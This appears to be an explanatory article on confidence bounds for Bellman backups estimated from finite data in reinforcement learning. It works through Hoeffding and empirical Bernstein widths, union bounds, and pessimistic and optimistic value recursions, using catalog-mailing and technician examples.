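# Confidence bounds on Bellman operators estimated from finite data

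## What is a Bellman backup, and why must it be estimated?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, the learner, observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new situation. The goal is to find a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which calculates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation it leads to.

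The backup can be calculated exactly when the learner knows how the world responds to each action. Usually the learner has only a finite set of records of past actions and their results, so it must approximate the backup with averages from those records. A confidence interval around the approximation gives a low and a high value for the action, and the learner can act on either. The better choice depends largely on whether the learner can still collect data.

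### The decision model

In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) studied a firm that sold clothes by mail and had to decide, on each mailing date, which customers should get a catalog. Each catalog cost about 65 cents to mail. Customers' purchases depended on earlier mailings as well as the latest one, so the firm could not judge a catalog by the orders that came in that week.

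The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process. At each step the customer is in some state s, and the firm takes an action a, here mailing or skipping. The action brings an average reward r(s,a), the profit for that period. The customer then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include whatever matters about the past. Mannor and colleagues described each customer by how recently and how often the customer had bought and how much the customer had spent, with four levels for each measure, giving 64 states. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state.

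Two states are enough to show the mechanics. Suppose that customers are either active or lapsed, with these invented figures:

| State | Action | Average reward | Chance that the customer is active next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Mail | $2.80 | 75% |
| Active | Skip | $1.00 | 50% |
| Lapsed | Mail | −$0.52 | 10% |
| Lapsed | Skip | $0.00 | 0% |

If the firm counts only immediate reward, it should never mail to a lapsed customer. Whether it should mail when later rewards also count depends on how large those rewards are for a reactivated customer and how heavily the firm discounts them.

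There are two common ways to keep the total reward finite. One is discounting, which multiplies a reward t periods ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon, the time scale over which future rewards still matter. For γ = 0.9, which is used below, it is 10 periods. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is also the maximum value any policy can have. The other way is to use a fixed horizon, where the process stops after H steps and the total is finite without discounting.

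### Values and the Bellman operator

The value of a policy π in state s is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The best value, V*(s), is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. The model always has at least one policy that achieves the best value from every state, so the learner never has to accept a lower value from one starting state to get a higher value from another.

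Now take any table V that assigns a number to each state, whether or not the numbers are right. The Bellman operator B turns it into a table with a number for each state and action:

(BV)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. A single entry is a Bellman backup, and the operator simply performs all of them together.

Put V(active) = $10 and V(lapsed) = $2 into the example. The backup for mailing to a lapsed customer is −0.52 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2), or $2.00. The backup for skipping is 0.9 × 2, or $1.80. For an active customer, mailing comes to $10.00 and skipping to $6.40. In both states the larger backup equals the number that went in, and this is the mark of the best values:

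V*(s) = max over a of (BV*)(s,a)

So $10 and $2 are the best values, and the best policy mails to everyone. Mailing to a lapsed customer loses 52 cents now, but the one-in-ten chance that the customer becomes active again outweighs that loss by 20 cents.

One can find V* by starting from any table, replacing each state's number with its largest backup, and repeating. If the table starts with all zeros, skipping the lapsed customer has the larger backup in the first three rounds, because the values for active customers do not yet include enough future profit. Mailing has the larger backup from the fourth round on.

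Repetition works because the operator is a contraction when γ is below 1. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in any state. A backup averages over next states with weights that add up to 1, so the two averages also differ by at most d. Discounting cuts that difference to at most γd, and taking the larger backup in each state cannot widen it again. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most γ. Only one table can stay unchanged, because a backup would bring two different tables closer together. In the example, the table of zeros starts $10 away from V*, and after 50 rounds the remaining error is at most about 5 cents. The same reasoning holds for a fixed policy if the backup uses the policy's own action in each state instead of the best one, and the process then converges to V^π.

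With a fixed horizon of H steps and no discounting, the Bellman backup is not a contraction, but it doesn't need to be. The value after the last step is zero, so one backup gives the values at the last step, a second gives the values at the step before, and H backups give the exact answer.

The operator is also monotone, meaning that if one table is at least as high as another in every state, its backups are at least as high for every action. This holds because probabilities are never negative, so raising the value of a next state cannot lower a backup. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states both properties in one theorem for the version that takes the best action, and *CertRL* (2020) contains computer-checked proofs of both for a fixed policy. Monotonicity preserves the direction of an error, so a table that is too low everywhere yields backups that are too low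 everywhere. This is why bounds on single backups can later become bounds on long-run value.

### The estimated operator

All of this takes r and P as known. A real firm has a file of records, each of which lists a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Write n(s,a), the count, for the number of records in which the firm took action a in state s. The natural estimates are averages:

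- r̂(s,a) is the mean reward over those n(s,a) records.
- P̂(s′|s,a) is the share of those records in which s′ came next.

Putting them in place of the true quantities gives the estimated operator:

(B̂V)(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) build the operator this way in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, and point out that the estimated backup can be read more simply as a plain average. Each record contributes one number to the average, its reward plus γ times the value of its next state. If the table V is chosen without looking at the records, the expected value of each number is the true backup, so the estimate is right on average, though it may be too high or too low in any particular data set.

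A backup depends on the transition probabilities only through an average, so a learner can estimate the individual probabilities poorly and still get a usable value. A process with S states has on the order of S² transition probabilities under a fixed policy, but Chen and colleagues show that, for a given discount factor and accuracy, on the order of S records (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to estimate the policy's value.

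If the count is zero, there is nothing to average, and the data contain no information about that action in that state. Buckman and colleagues leave the estimates undefined in this case and prove results that hold for any values filled in. In their grid experiments, they filled in random values. Mannor and colleagues assume that every action has at least one record in every state, and suggest using prior beliefs for untried actions.

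### How far off an estimate can be

A mailing to the lapsed customer might earn 65 cents, net of its cost, if the customer comes back, and lose 65 cents otherwise. With a one-in-ten chance of return, this gives the average loss of 52 cents in the table. Even if the firm knows the correct values of the next states, $10 and $2, each record contributes either $9.65 or $1.15, while the true backup is $2.00.

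With ten records, the estimated backup depends on how many of the ten customers happened to return:

| Customers who return, out of ten | Probability | Estimated backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | $1.15 |
| One | 39% | $2.00 |
| Two | 19% | $2.85 |
| Three or more | 7% | $3.70 or higher |

Skipping is worth $1.80, so mailing looks like the worse choice in about a third of all such data sets, although it is better. The estimated backup for mailing is more than 40 percent too high in about a quarter of all these data sets.

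You can't tell this from the estimate alone, because a figure of $2.85 looks the same whether it comes from ten records or ten million. Agreement among the records is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. When no customer returns, all ten records contribute exactly $1.15, and the sample shows no spread. Buckman and colleagues give a more extreme example, an action whose reward is 1 on one try in a hundred and 0 otherwise. After a single try, its estimated reward is either 0 or 1, and an estimate of 1 makes the action look perfect.

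The shares P̂ are never negative and add up to 1, so the estimated operator is monotone and a contraction, like the true one. Applying it repeatedly leads to a single stable table, but that table contains the best values for a world in which the recorded frequencies are the true probabilities. A learner that relies on this table may pick an action because its value was overestimated, which does the most harm when no new data can correct the mistake.

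The errors can be sizable even in large commercial databases. Mannor and colleagues divided the histories of 1.72 million customers, containing 164 million observations, into 250 subsamples of roughly 657,000 observations each. A typical subsample had an average of about 10,000 observations per state. They estimated the value of the firm's existing policy separately from each subsample, with a discount factor of 0.98. The full data gave $28.54 per customer, averaged over the states. The 250 estimates had a standard deviation of $0.97 around their mean, and the 95 percent interval ran from $26.59 to $30.49, a range of about 14 percent of the full-data value. The researchers could observe this spread only because they had 250 subsamples to compare. A firm with a single dataset of that size would have only one estimate, but it could use its observation counts to compute how wide an interval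 around that estimate needs to be.

### Randomness and ignorance

The outcome of a mailing is uncertain for two reasons. The first is that customers are unpredictable, so even if the firm knew that exactly 10 percent of lapsed customers return, it could not tell which ones. This is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is that the firm does not know the return rate and has to estimate it. This is epistemic uncertainty. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. As the flips accumulate, the estimated probability of heads approaches the true value, but the next flip remains just as random.

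A Bellman backup is an expected value, so it already averages over the randomness in the world. A confidence interval around an estimated backup instead measures uncertainty about that average. This uncertainty comes from the same randomness, because differences between individual customers make a small sample misleading. If every lapsed customer reacted to a catalog in the same way, one record would be enough to know the average.

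The distinction matters to the firm because its profit adds up over many customers, so the luck of individual purchases mostly cancels out. An error in the estimated return rate does not cancel, because it affects the forecast for every customer in the same direction. More data reduces this error. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) reported an earlier version of the catalog study in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*. They found that the standard deviation of the estimated value fell from about 6 percent of that value to about 3 percent as the data per segment grew from 0.66 million to 16.26 million transactions.

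But more data help only if they bear on the unknown quantity. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example in which a hidden coin flip determines the outcome in one region, and all the training data come from another region, where outcomes don't depend on the coin. No amount of such data reduces the ignorance about the coin, but a single observation from the first region removes it. When a small share η of the data comes from the first region, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/η. The catalog firm would be in the same position if it had never mailed to lapsed customers. It could learn about their return rate from a modest test mailing, but not from another million records of its existing mailings.

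### Online learning and fixed data

The subject divides into two settings, depending on whether the learner can run that test mailing. In online learning it can, because its own actions produce new data. If it tries an action because the estimate looks good, the result enters the file, the count goes up and the estimate moves towards the true value. But trying an action to learn about it may mean giving up the reward from repeating one already known to work, so the learner has to balance information against reward.

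When the data are fixed, which is often called the offline setting, the learner must choose a policy without collecting more data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a treatment policy learned from hospital records, which nobody should put into use without some assurance that it improves on current practice. In Steier's terms, an offline learner inherits its coverage of states and actions from earlier decision-makers instead of creating its own, as an online learner does. If the doctors in those records almost never gave a certain drug to a certain kind of patient, the count for that pair stays low no matter how long the learner computes.

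Theorists also study an easier setting in which the learner can query a simulator for any state and action, as many times as the budget allows. This isolates the estimation problem of how far a backup estimated from a given number of samples can be from the true one.

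## How far can an estimated backup lie from the true one?

Suppose a technician can do a job in two ways, a routine action and a rare one. In past records, the routine action succeeded in 280 of 400 tries and the rare action in 3 of 4. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the job ends either way, so the true backup of each action is its chance of success. The estimated backups are 0.70 for the routine action and 0.75 for the rare one.

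The rare action has the higher estimate, but that estimate comes from only four tries. A confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty. It extends an equal width on either side of the estimate, and the width is large enough that the interval misses the true backup with probability at most δ′, a small number the learner chooses in advance. Buckman and colleagues call such a bound on the error of a backup the "Bellman uncertainty".

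### The Hoeffding width

The simplest width depends only on the count, the range of the values and δ′. Suppose that the numbers which the records contribute to the estimated backup are independent, that they all lie in an interval of length R, and that each has the true backup as its expected value. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the estimated backup lies within

w = R √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) )

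of the true one. This is a form of Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it for R = 1 and for errors in one direction only, with ln(1/δ) where the two-sided width has ln(2/δ′).

The proof turns a statement about averages into one about exponentials, which are easier to multiply. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the contributions and μ for the true backup, and consider the chance that the average exceeds μ by t or more. For any positive number λ, this happens exactly when exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) reaches exp(λnt). A positive random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so the chance is at most

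E[exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − μ))] / exp(λnt)

Because the records are independent, the mean in the numerator is a product of n separate means, one for each record. Each of these is at most exp(λ²R²/8). The constant 8 comes from the fact that a quantity which stays within an interval of length R has a variance of at most R²/4. Multiplying the n factors bounds the chance by exp(nλ²R²/8 − λnt). This holds for every λ, and λ = 4t/R² makes it smallest:

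P(average − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/R²)

The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. Adding the two bounds gives 2 exp(−2nt²/R²). We set this equal to δ′ and solve for t to get the width.

The bound is proportional to the range R. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, R equals the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. If the learner knows the rewards, only the next state is uncertain, and R falls to γ/(1−γ), or 9 for the same γ.

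The failure probability δ′ affects the interval's width much less, because it enters only through the square root of a logarithm. Making δ′ a thousand times smaller, from 0.025 to 0.000025, widens the interval by only about 60 percent.

The count n is under the square root, so four times the data halve the width. The sum of n independent errors typically grows only as √n, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Dividing the sum by n leaves an average error that shrinks as 1/√n. The routine action has a hundred times as many records as the rare one, so its interval is a tenth as wide. With R = 1 and δ′ = 0.025:

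| Action | Successes | Estimated backup | Width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 280 of 400 | 0.70 | 0.074 | [0.626, 0.774] |
| Rare | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.740 | [0.010, 1] |

For the rare action, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.490. A chance of success cannot exceed 1, so the learner can cut the interval off there without excluding any value the true backup could have. The shortened interval still contains the routine action's entire interval, so given these data, the rare action could be better or far worse than the routine one.

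The figure of 97.5 percent means that at least 97.5 percent of the data sets the technician might have collected would give an interval containing the true backup. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true backup, which would also depend on what the technician believed before collecting the data.

Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative bounds because it holds for every distribution within the range. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, binomial probabilities give an interval directly. At the same confidence, this interval is roughly [0.15, 0.997] for the rare action, with a lower end much higher than 0.010. The binomial calculation does not apply when contributions to a backup take many different values, as they usually do.

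Solving the formula for n shows how many records a given width requires:

n = R² ln(2/δ′) / (2w²)

In the catalog example, each mailing to a lapsed customer contributed either $9.65 or $1.15, a range of $8.50. With ten records, the width is $3.98, about twenty times the 20-cent advantage of mailing over skipping. Getting the width down to 20 cents takes about 3,960 records.

### An action with no records

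When n = 0, the formula divides by zero. The learner then knows only the backup's range, so the interval should cover that full range. In this case, Chen and colleagues assign equal probabilities to all next states, so that the estimated operator still has a valid row, and set the width to at least 1/(1−γ). Any two averages of values between 0 and 1/(1−γ) differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so the interval holds whatever probabilities they assign.

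A program can get the same result by using max(1, n) in place of n. At δ′ = 0.025, one record gives a width of 1.48 times the range, so clipping reduces the interval to the full range. Two records give a width slightly greater than the range, so a single Hoeffding interval at this confidence level cannot rule out any value in the range until there are three records.

Filling in a default value without a confidence interval is riskier. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, review estimators that set both the reward and the transition probabilities to zero when the count is zero. If rewards are never negative, this gives an untried action the lowest possible value, zero. That does little harm in their setting because they evaluate one given policy and assume that the data cover whatever it does. A learner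 that compares many policies cannot rely on such coverage.

### Using the observed variance

Two actions with the same sample count have the same Hoeffding width, even if one gives nearly the same outcome every time and the other's outcomes vary widely. In a Bellman backup, this width is larger than necessary when an action leads only to states of similar value, because the range R has to cover the values of all states in the process.

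Bennett's inequality makes use of the variance σ² of the contributions. For a range of 1 and errors in one direction, the estimate is off by at most

√( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. When σ² is small the second part dominates, and it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The drawback is that the learner doesn't know σ². Maurer and Pontil therefore replace it with the sample variance V, the sum of squared distances from the average divided by n − 1:

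√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

This is the empirical Bernstein bound. Its constants come from combining Bennett's inequality with Maurer and Pontil's result that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n−1)). Each of the two is allowed to fail with probability δ/2, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). Substituting this upper bound on the standard deviation into Bennett's inequality adds at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n−1), and this 2 plus the 1/3 already in Bennett's inequality makes 7/3.

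An interval has to guard against errors in both directions. Halving the failure probability once more gives the width for a range R:

w = √( 2V ln(4/δ′) / n ) + 7R ln(4/δ′) / (3(n−1))

Published versions differ slightly in how they compute the variance. Chen and colleagues divide by n in the variance and by n − 1 under the root, which gives the same result as the theorem. In *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) divide by n in both places, which makes the variance part narrower than the theorem allows, by about 0.1 percent with 400 records and 13 percent with four.

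Take a third action, also with 400 records, whose payoffs could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 but have an observed variance of only 0.01. At δ′ = 0.025 the two formulas give these widths:

| Records | Observed variance | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, steady payoffs | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.046 |
| 400, routine action | 0.21 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| 4, rare action | 0.25 | 0.740 | 4.74 |

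The steady action's interval shrinks by more than a third. For the routine action, the empirical Bernstein width is the larger of the two, because success-or-failure data with a success rate of 0.70 has close to the maximum possible variance. With 400 records of such data, using the variance narrows the interval only if the success rate is above about 0.92 or below about 0.08. At a rate of 0.70, the empirical Bernstein width would become the smaller one only after about 340,000 records.

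For the rare action, the width is several times the whole range. Most of it, 3.95, comes from the term that doesn't depend on the variance, so that much would have remained even if all four results had been identical. This term protects against samples that vary less than the underlying process, such as the ten lapsed customers, none of whom returned. With fewer than 66 records, it alone exceeds Hoeffding's width at this δ′.

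The gain is larger when R is large and the data are plentiful. Suppose values in the process range from 0 to 10, but one action always leads to contributions between 6.0 and 6.4. After 40,000 records, the Hoeffding width is 0.074. The empirical Bernstein width is about 0.006, even if the contributions vary as much as those limits allow. The gain is smaller for the lapsed customers, where a width of 20 cents takes about 2,560 records instead of 3,960 if the observed variance is close to the true one.

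Tossou and colleagues apply these widths to transition probabilities. If the data contain no transition from a certain state and action to some next state, the observed variance for that transition is zero, and the width on its probability is of order 1/n. The older algorithm UCRL2 bounds all the probabilities for a state and action together, and could allow an error of order √(S/n) for the same transition, where S is the number of states.

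### Making all the intervals hold at once

The interval for each of the two actions misses the true value with probability at most 2.5 percent. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum, 5 percent, however the errors depend on each other. In the example, δ = 0.05 bounds the probability that at least one interval misses, and δ′ = δ/2 bounds the probability for each interval.

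The learner needs this joint guarantee because it compares all the intervals before choosing an action, and it may choose an action because that action's interval misses the true backup. With 64 states and two actions, the catalog firm has 128 intervals. If each missed with probability 5 percent, about six would miss in a typical data set, and the firm would not know which.

With S states and A actions, an even split gives δ′ = δ/(SA), and the Hoeffding width becomes

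w = R √( ln(2SA/δ) / (2n) )

The width grows slowly with the number of intervals, again because of the logarithm. For 400 records, a range of 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.074 with two intervals, 0.103 with 128 and 0.148 with a million.

So far the count has been a given number, but when a learner collects its own data, the count may depend on the results. For example, a learner that gives up on an action after a few early failures has a small count precisely when its estimate is low. The union bound can also handle this if the interval is valid for every count that might have occurred. Allowing for any count from 1 to 400 raises the routine action's width from 0.074 to 0.114. Tossou and colleagues, whose algorithm learns online, divide the failure probability by a term that includes the numbers of states and actions and the logarithm of the elapsed time.

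Records from one long run through the process may also depend on each other. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality covers this case. It requires only that each record's error, its contribution minus its expected value, has a mean of zero given everything before it. Chen and colleagues give a form with width R√(2 ln(2/δ′)/n), twice Hoeffding's, because it allows each error to lie anywhere between −R and R.

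### When the values come from the same data

The technician's job ends after one action, so the calculation uses no next-state values. A longer process does use them, and a learner normally calculates the table V of these values from the same records. The proof above then fails, because it assumes V was fixed before anyone looked at the data.

If the table of values is chosen after looking at the data, the estimated average of the next state's value can be wrong by almost the whole range. Suppose an action leads to one of a million equally likely next states, and the data contain 400 records of it. Someone looks at the records and then builds a table that assigns 1 to every next state in them and 0 to all the others. The estimated average is 1, while the true average is at most 0.0004. The error far exceeds the Hoeffding width of 0.074 because Hoeffding's inequality does not apply when the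 records' contributions no longer have the true average as their expected value.

A learner's table can depend on the records in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose an unusually large share of the catalog firm's lapsed customers happened to return. The estimated value of a lapsed customer would be too high. The estimated value of an active customer would also be too high, because active customers may lapse later, and the backup for mailing to lapsed customers uses that value. The errors in the transition estimate and the table would therefore go in the same direction. This problem would not arise if the process could never return to a state and each state and action had its own independent samples, because the later values would then rest on other records.

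One way around the difficulty is to apply the inequality only to the true best table V*. V* is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the data, so the simple proof holds for its backup. The learner's table equals V* plus an error, and the backup of that error involves the product of two small errors, one in the table and one in the transition estimate. Chen and colleagues show that this product becomes negligible with enough data, but the number of records needed may grow as a power of the number of states, so moderate samples require a better argument.

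The learner can split the sample, calculating the table V from one half of the records and the backup from the other. V then doesn't depend on the second half, so the simple proof applies. With 400 records, the split raises the width from 0.074 to 0.105. But this bound covers only one backup of one table, and finding the best values takes many rounds. Each round produces a new table that needs fresh records. Dividing the 400 records among fifty rounds would leave eight per round and a width of 0.523. Chen and colleagues note that some earlier analyses assumed fresh samples in every round to simplify the proof, which meant they needed more data.

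Another option is to make the interval valid for every value function the learner could end up with. There are infinitely many, but covering a finite number is enough. Suppose there are 64 states and values lie between 0 and 1. Once the data are fixed, the error in the average next-state value is linear in the value function, so it is largest when each state's value is either 0 or 1. That leaves 2⁶⁴ value functions to cover. Each corresponds to a set of next states, and its error is the error in the estimated probability of landing in that set. A union bound over all 2⁶⁴ gives a width of 0.247 with 400 records.

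This width grows roughly as the square root of the number of states. Beyond about 1,150 states it exceeds the whole range, which fits the example with a million next states, where no useful bound can hold for all tables. The same loss occurs in calculations over several steps. Yin and colleagues compare two error bounds for evaluating a given policy over H steps. The bound that goes through the whole transition estimate is larger than the one from a finer analysis by a factor of H times S, ignoring logarithms.

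If the possible tables form a smaller family, such as tables whose values depend on a few features, a much smaller grid of representative tables can come close to every member. Maurer and Pontil prove a version of the empirical Bernstein bound for infinite families of this kind. Its constants are larger, with 18 instead of 2 under the root and 15 instead of 7/3.

**Leave-one-out arguments.** A third repair uses all the records and still largely avoids this drawback. To check the backups in a state s, Chen and colleagues construct an auxiliary model in which every action in s leads back to s and earns a constant reward with discounted total u. Everything else stays as in the estimated model. The best values of the auxiliary model do not depend on the records from s, so for any fixed u they can serve as a table for the simple proof.

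If u equals the estimated value of s, the auxiliary model has the same best values as the full estimated model. Those values satisfy the auxiliary model's equations, because the equation for s sets its value to u and the equations for the other states are unchanged. The equations have only one solution. In the catalog example, the auxiliary model treats a lapsed customer as someone who never returns and is worth exactly $2. The value of an active customer then solves V = 2.80 + 0.9 × (0.75V + 0.25 × 2), which gives $10, as before.

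The right u depends on the records from s, but it is a single number, so Chen and colleagues lay a grid over its possible range, with one more point than there are records per state and action, and apply the union bound to the grid. One of the points must lie close to the right u, and a small change in u has a small effect on the whole table. For instance, raising the lapsed customer's value from $2.00 to $2.10 raises the active customer's from $10.00 to about $10.07. With 400 records per state and action, the union bound covers 401 tables, however many states there are. The width is 0.119, including a small allowance for the distance to the nearest grid point.

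The following widths are for a single backup with 400 records, 64 states, next-state values between 0 and 1 and δ′ = 0.025:

| Treatment of the value table | Width |
|---|---|
| Table fixed in advance | 0.074 |
| Half the records for the table, half for the backup | 0.105 |
| Leave-one-out with 401 auxiliary tables | 0.119 |
| All possible tables at once | 0.247 |
| Fresh records in each of 50 rounds | 0.523 |

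The leave-one-out width applies to the final table, which the learner calculates from all the data. Splitting the data in half gives an interval for a backup estimated from one half only if the table was made from the other half. Chen and colleagues also use the leave-one-out argument for Bernstein widths and extend it to learners that subtract the width in every round.

### What an interval assumes

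All these widths assume that the records come from the process in which the learner will act. If customers' habits have changed since the firm collected its data, the interval describes the old habits. The widths also assume that each record is a separate try. If the 400 tries of the routine action were really 100 tries, each entered four times, the estimate would still be 0.70, but the correct width would be 0.148 instead of 0.074.

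The state must include everything that affects both the choice of action and its result. Suppose the technician used the rare action only on easy jobs, where it works 90 percent of the time, and it works 20 percent of the time on hard jobs. If half of all future jobs are hard, its true chance of success is 55 percent. But if the records don't distinguish easy jobs from hard ones, 40,000 of them would give an interval of about 0.90 ± 0.007, and more data from the same technician would only narrow it around the wrong value.

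The range R must be known beforehand, because a sample may not include the most extreme outcomes. Suppose an action has a reward of 1 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 with probability 0.001, for an average of about −1. In two-thirds of samples of 400 records, the loss never occurs. A learner that inferred a range of 0 to 1 from such a sample would report an interval of about [0.926, 1]. With the correct range of 2,001, the width is 148, which is valid but of little use. An assumption about how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer can replace a strict limit. For example, Chen and colleagues use a similar width for rewards with normally distributed noise, which has no largest value.

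Even when all these conditions hold, the interval covers only sampling error, which comes from having n records instead of infinitely many. In their summary of methods for evaluating a policy, Yin and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the best methods falls in proportion to 1/n when the model is correct. A misspecified model adds a squared bias that stays the same however large n becomes.

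Some other errors are easy to add to the width. Chen and colleagues add 5/N, where N is the total number of records, to cover the small error from stopping the repeated backups after a finite number of rounds. They can do this because they know how large that error can be. The records don't show how large the effect of an unrecorded variable can be, so any allowance for it has to come from other knowledge about how the data arose.

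## How do intervals on single backups become bounds on long-run value?

The interval around an estimated backup covers one action, and the learner takes the values of the next states as given. A learner that plans several steps ahead needs bounds on the total reward it will earn under a policy. It can calculate them by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it subtracts the width from the estimated backup to get a lower bound, or adds the width to get an upper bound.

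### The two recursions

Consider a process with H steps and no discounting, in which rewards are never negative. Let M_h be the largest total reward that is still possible from step h on. The learner earns nothing after the last step, so both tables start with zeros there. For each earlier step the learner computes

L_h(s,a) = max{ (B̂L_{h+1})(s,a) − w(s,a), 0 }

U_h(s,a) = min{ (B̂U_{h+1})(s,a) + w(s,a), M_h }

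The value of a state is its largest action value, so L_h(s) is the maximum of L_h(s,a) over the actions, and U_h(s) is the maximum of U_h(s,a). Chen and colleagues use the lower recursion in this form. The limits 0 and M_h exclude values that no policy could have.

Both recursions take the maximum over actions. The lower one uses a pessimistic estimate of how the environment will respond, but it still values each state as if the learner will later choose the action with the highest lower bound.

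With discounting, B̂ contains the factor γ, and the limit is 1/(1−γ) at every step if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In this case, the learner repeats the recursion until the table stops changing.

Suppose the technician from the last section must open a sealed unit before choosing between the routine and the rare action. The unit opened in 90 of 100 past tries, and the job earns nothing if it stays shut. At δ′ = 0.025, the width for 100 records is 0.148.

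| Step | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice: routine action | 0.626 | 0.774 |
| Choice: rare action | 0.010 | 1 |
| Choice: larger of the two | 0.626 (routine) | 1 (rare) |
| Opening the unit | 0.9 × 0.626 − 0.148 = 0.415 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.148 = 1.048, cut to 1 |

The lower-bound learner chooses the routine action, and its lower bound on the expected share of jobs finished is 41.5 percent. The upper-bound learner chooses the rare action, and its upper bound is 100 percent, which excludes no possible value. There are now three intervals, so the probability that at least one fails to contain its true value is at most 7.5 percent.

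### Why the values come out in order

Write π_L for the policy that picks the action with the highest lower value in every state. If all the intervals hold, then in every state

L ≤ V^{π_L} ≤ V* ≤ U

The middle inequality is true by definition, because no policy has a higher value than the optimal one. The other two follow by backward induction, starting after the last step, where all values are zero. Suppose that L_{h+1} is at most the true value of π_L in every state at step h+1, and let a be the action that π_L takes in state s at step h.

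- Because the interval holds, subtracting the width from the estimated backup of L_{h+1} gives at most the true backup, (BL_{h+1})(s,a).
- Because B is monotone, replacing L_{h+1} with the higher table of true values can only raise that backup. The result is exactly the true value of π_L in state s.
- Raising a negative number to zero cannot push it above the true value, which is never negative.

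So L_h is nowhere above the true value at step h either, and the argument carries back to the first step.

For the upper value, take the action a* that the best policy chooses. Adding the width to the estimated backup of U_{h+1} gives at least the true backup of U_{h+1}, and by monotonicity this is at least the true backup of V*, which equals V*_h(s). Capping the result at M_h preserves this bound because V* never exceeds M_h. The upper-bound learner chooses another action only if that action's upper value is at least as high, so the bound still holds.

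The proof requires each interval to hold for the table that the learner backs up, and that table is itself computed from the data. In the technician's case, the simple width is enough because the records of opening the unit are separate from the records used to compute the later values.

With discounting there is no last step to start from, so Chen and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose L exceeds the true value of π_L in some state, and let e > 0 be the largest excess. In the state where the excess is e, it is at most γ times the average excess over the next states, and therefore at most γe. This is impossible because γ is below 1 and e is positive.

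### The true value of the upper-bound policy

The ordering guarantees that the lower-bound policy's true value is at least L. The true value of the upper-bound policy, π_U, is at most V*, and so at most U, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it is close to U.

Suppose the true success rates are 0.9 for opening the unit, 0.70 for the routine action and 0.30 for the rare one, all within their intervals. The lower-bound policy then earns 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, the best possible value. The upper-bound policy earns 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, although its upper value was 1. This is less than the lower-bound policy's guaranteed value of 0.415.

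Every statement the two learners used was correct. The upper bound of 1 on the best value is valid, but the upper-bound learner used it to predict the value of the policy it chose.

### How widths add up along a path

In the example, the point estimate for the routine plan is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, and the lower value is 0.215 below it. This difference is the first width (0.148) plus 0.9 times the second width (0.074), because the second width counts only to the extent that the technician expects to reach the choice.

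The same holds for any fixed policy. If no clipping occurs and the widths do not depend on the table, the distance between its estimated value and its lower value is

w(s₀,a₀) + γ E[w(s₁,a₁)] + γ² E[w(s₂,a₂)] + …

The expectations are taken over the states the policy would visit in the estimated model. Buckman and colleagues call this kind of bound "value uncertainty", as opposed to the Bellman uncertainty of one backup. The learner can calculate the bound because it depends only on the estimated model and the interval widths.

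To see how far L can fall below the best value, one has to follow the best policy through the true process. For its action a* in state s,

V*(s) − L(s) ≤ 2w(s,a*) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a*) (V*(s′) − L(s′))

The width appears twice because the estimate may already be too low by a full width before the learner subtracts another. Applying the inequality again to each next state shows that V* − L is at most twice the discounted sum of widths along the best policy's path. Chen and colleagues derive this bound, which is the starting point for guarantees about how much data the lower-bound policy needs.

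The same steps give a bound for the upper-bound policy, but the widths are those along its own path:

U(s) − V^{π_U}(s) ≤ 2w(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) (U(s′) − V^{π_U}(s′)), where a = π_U(s)

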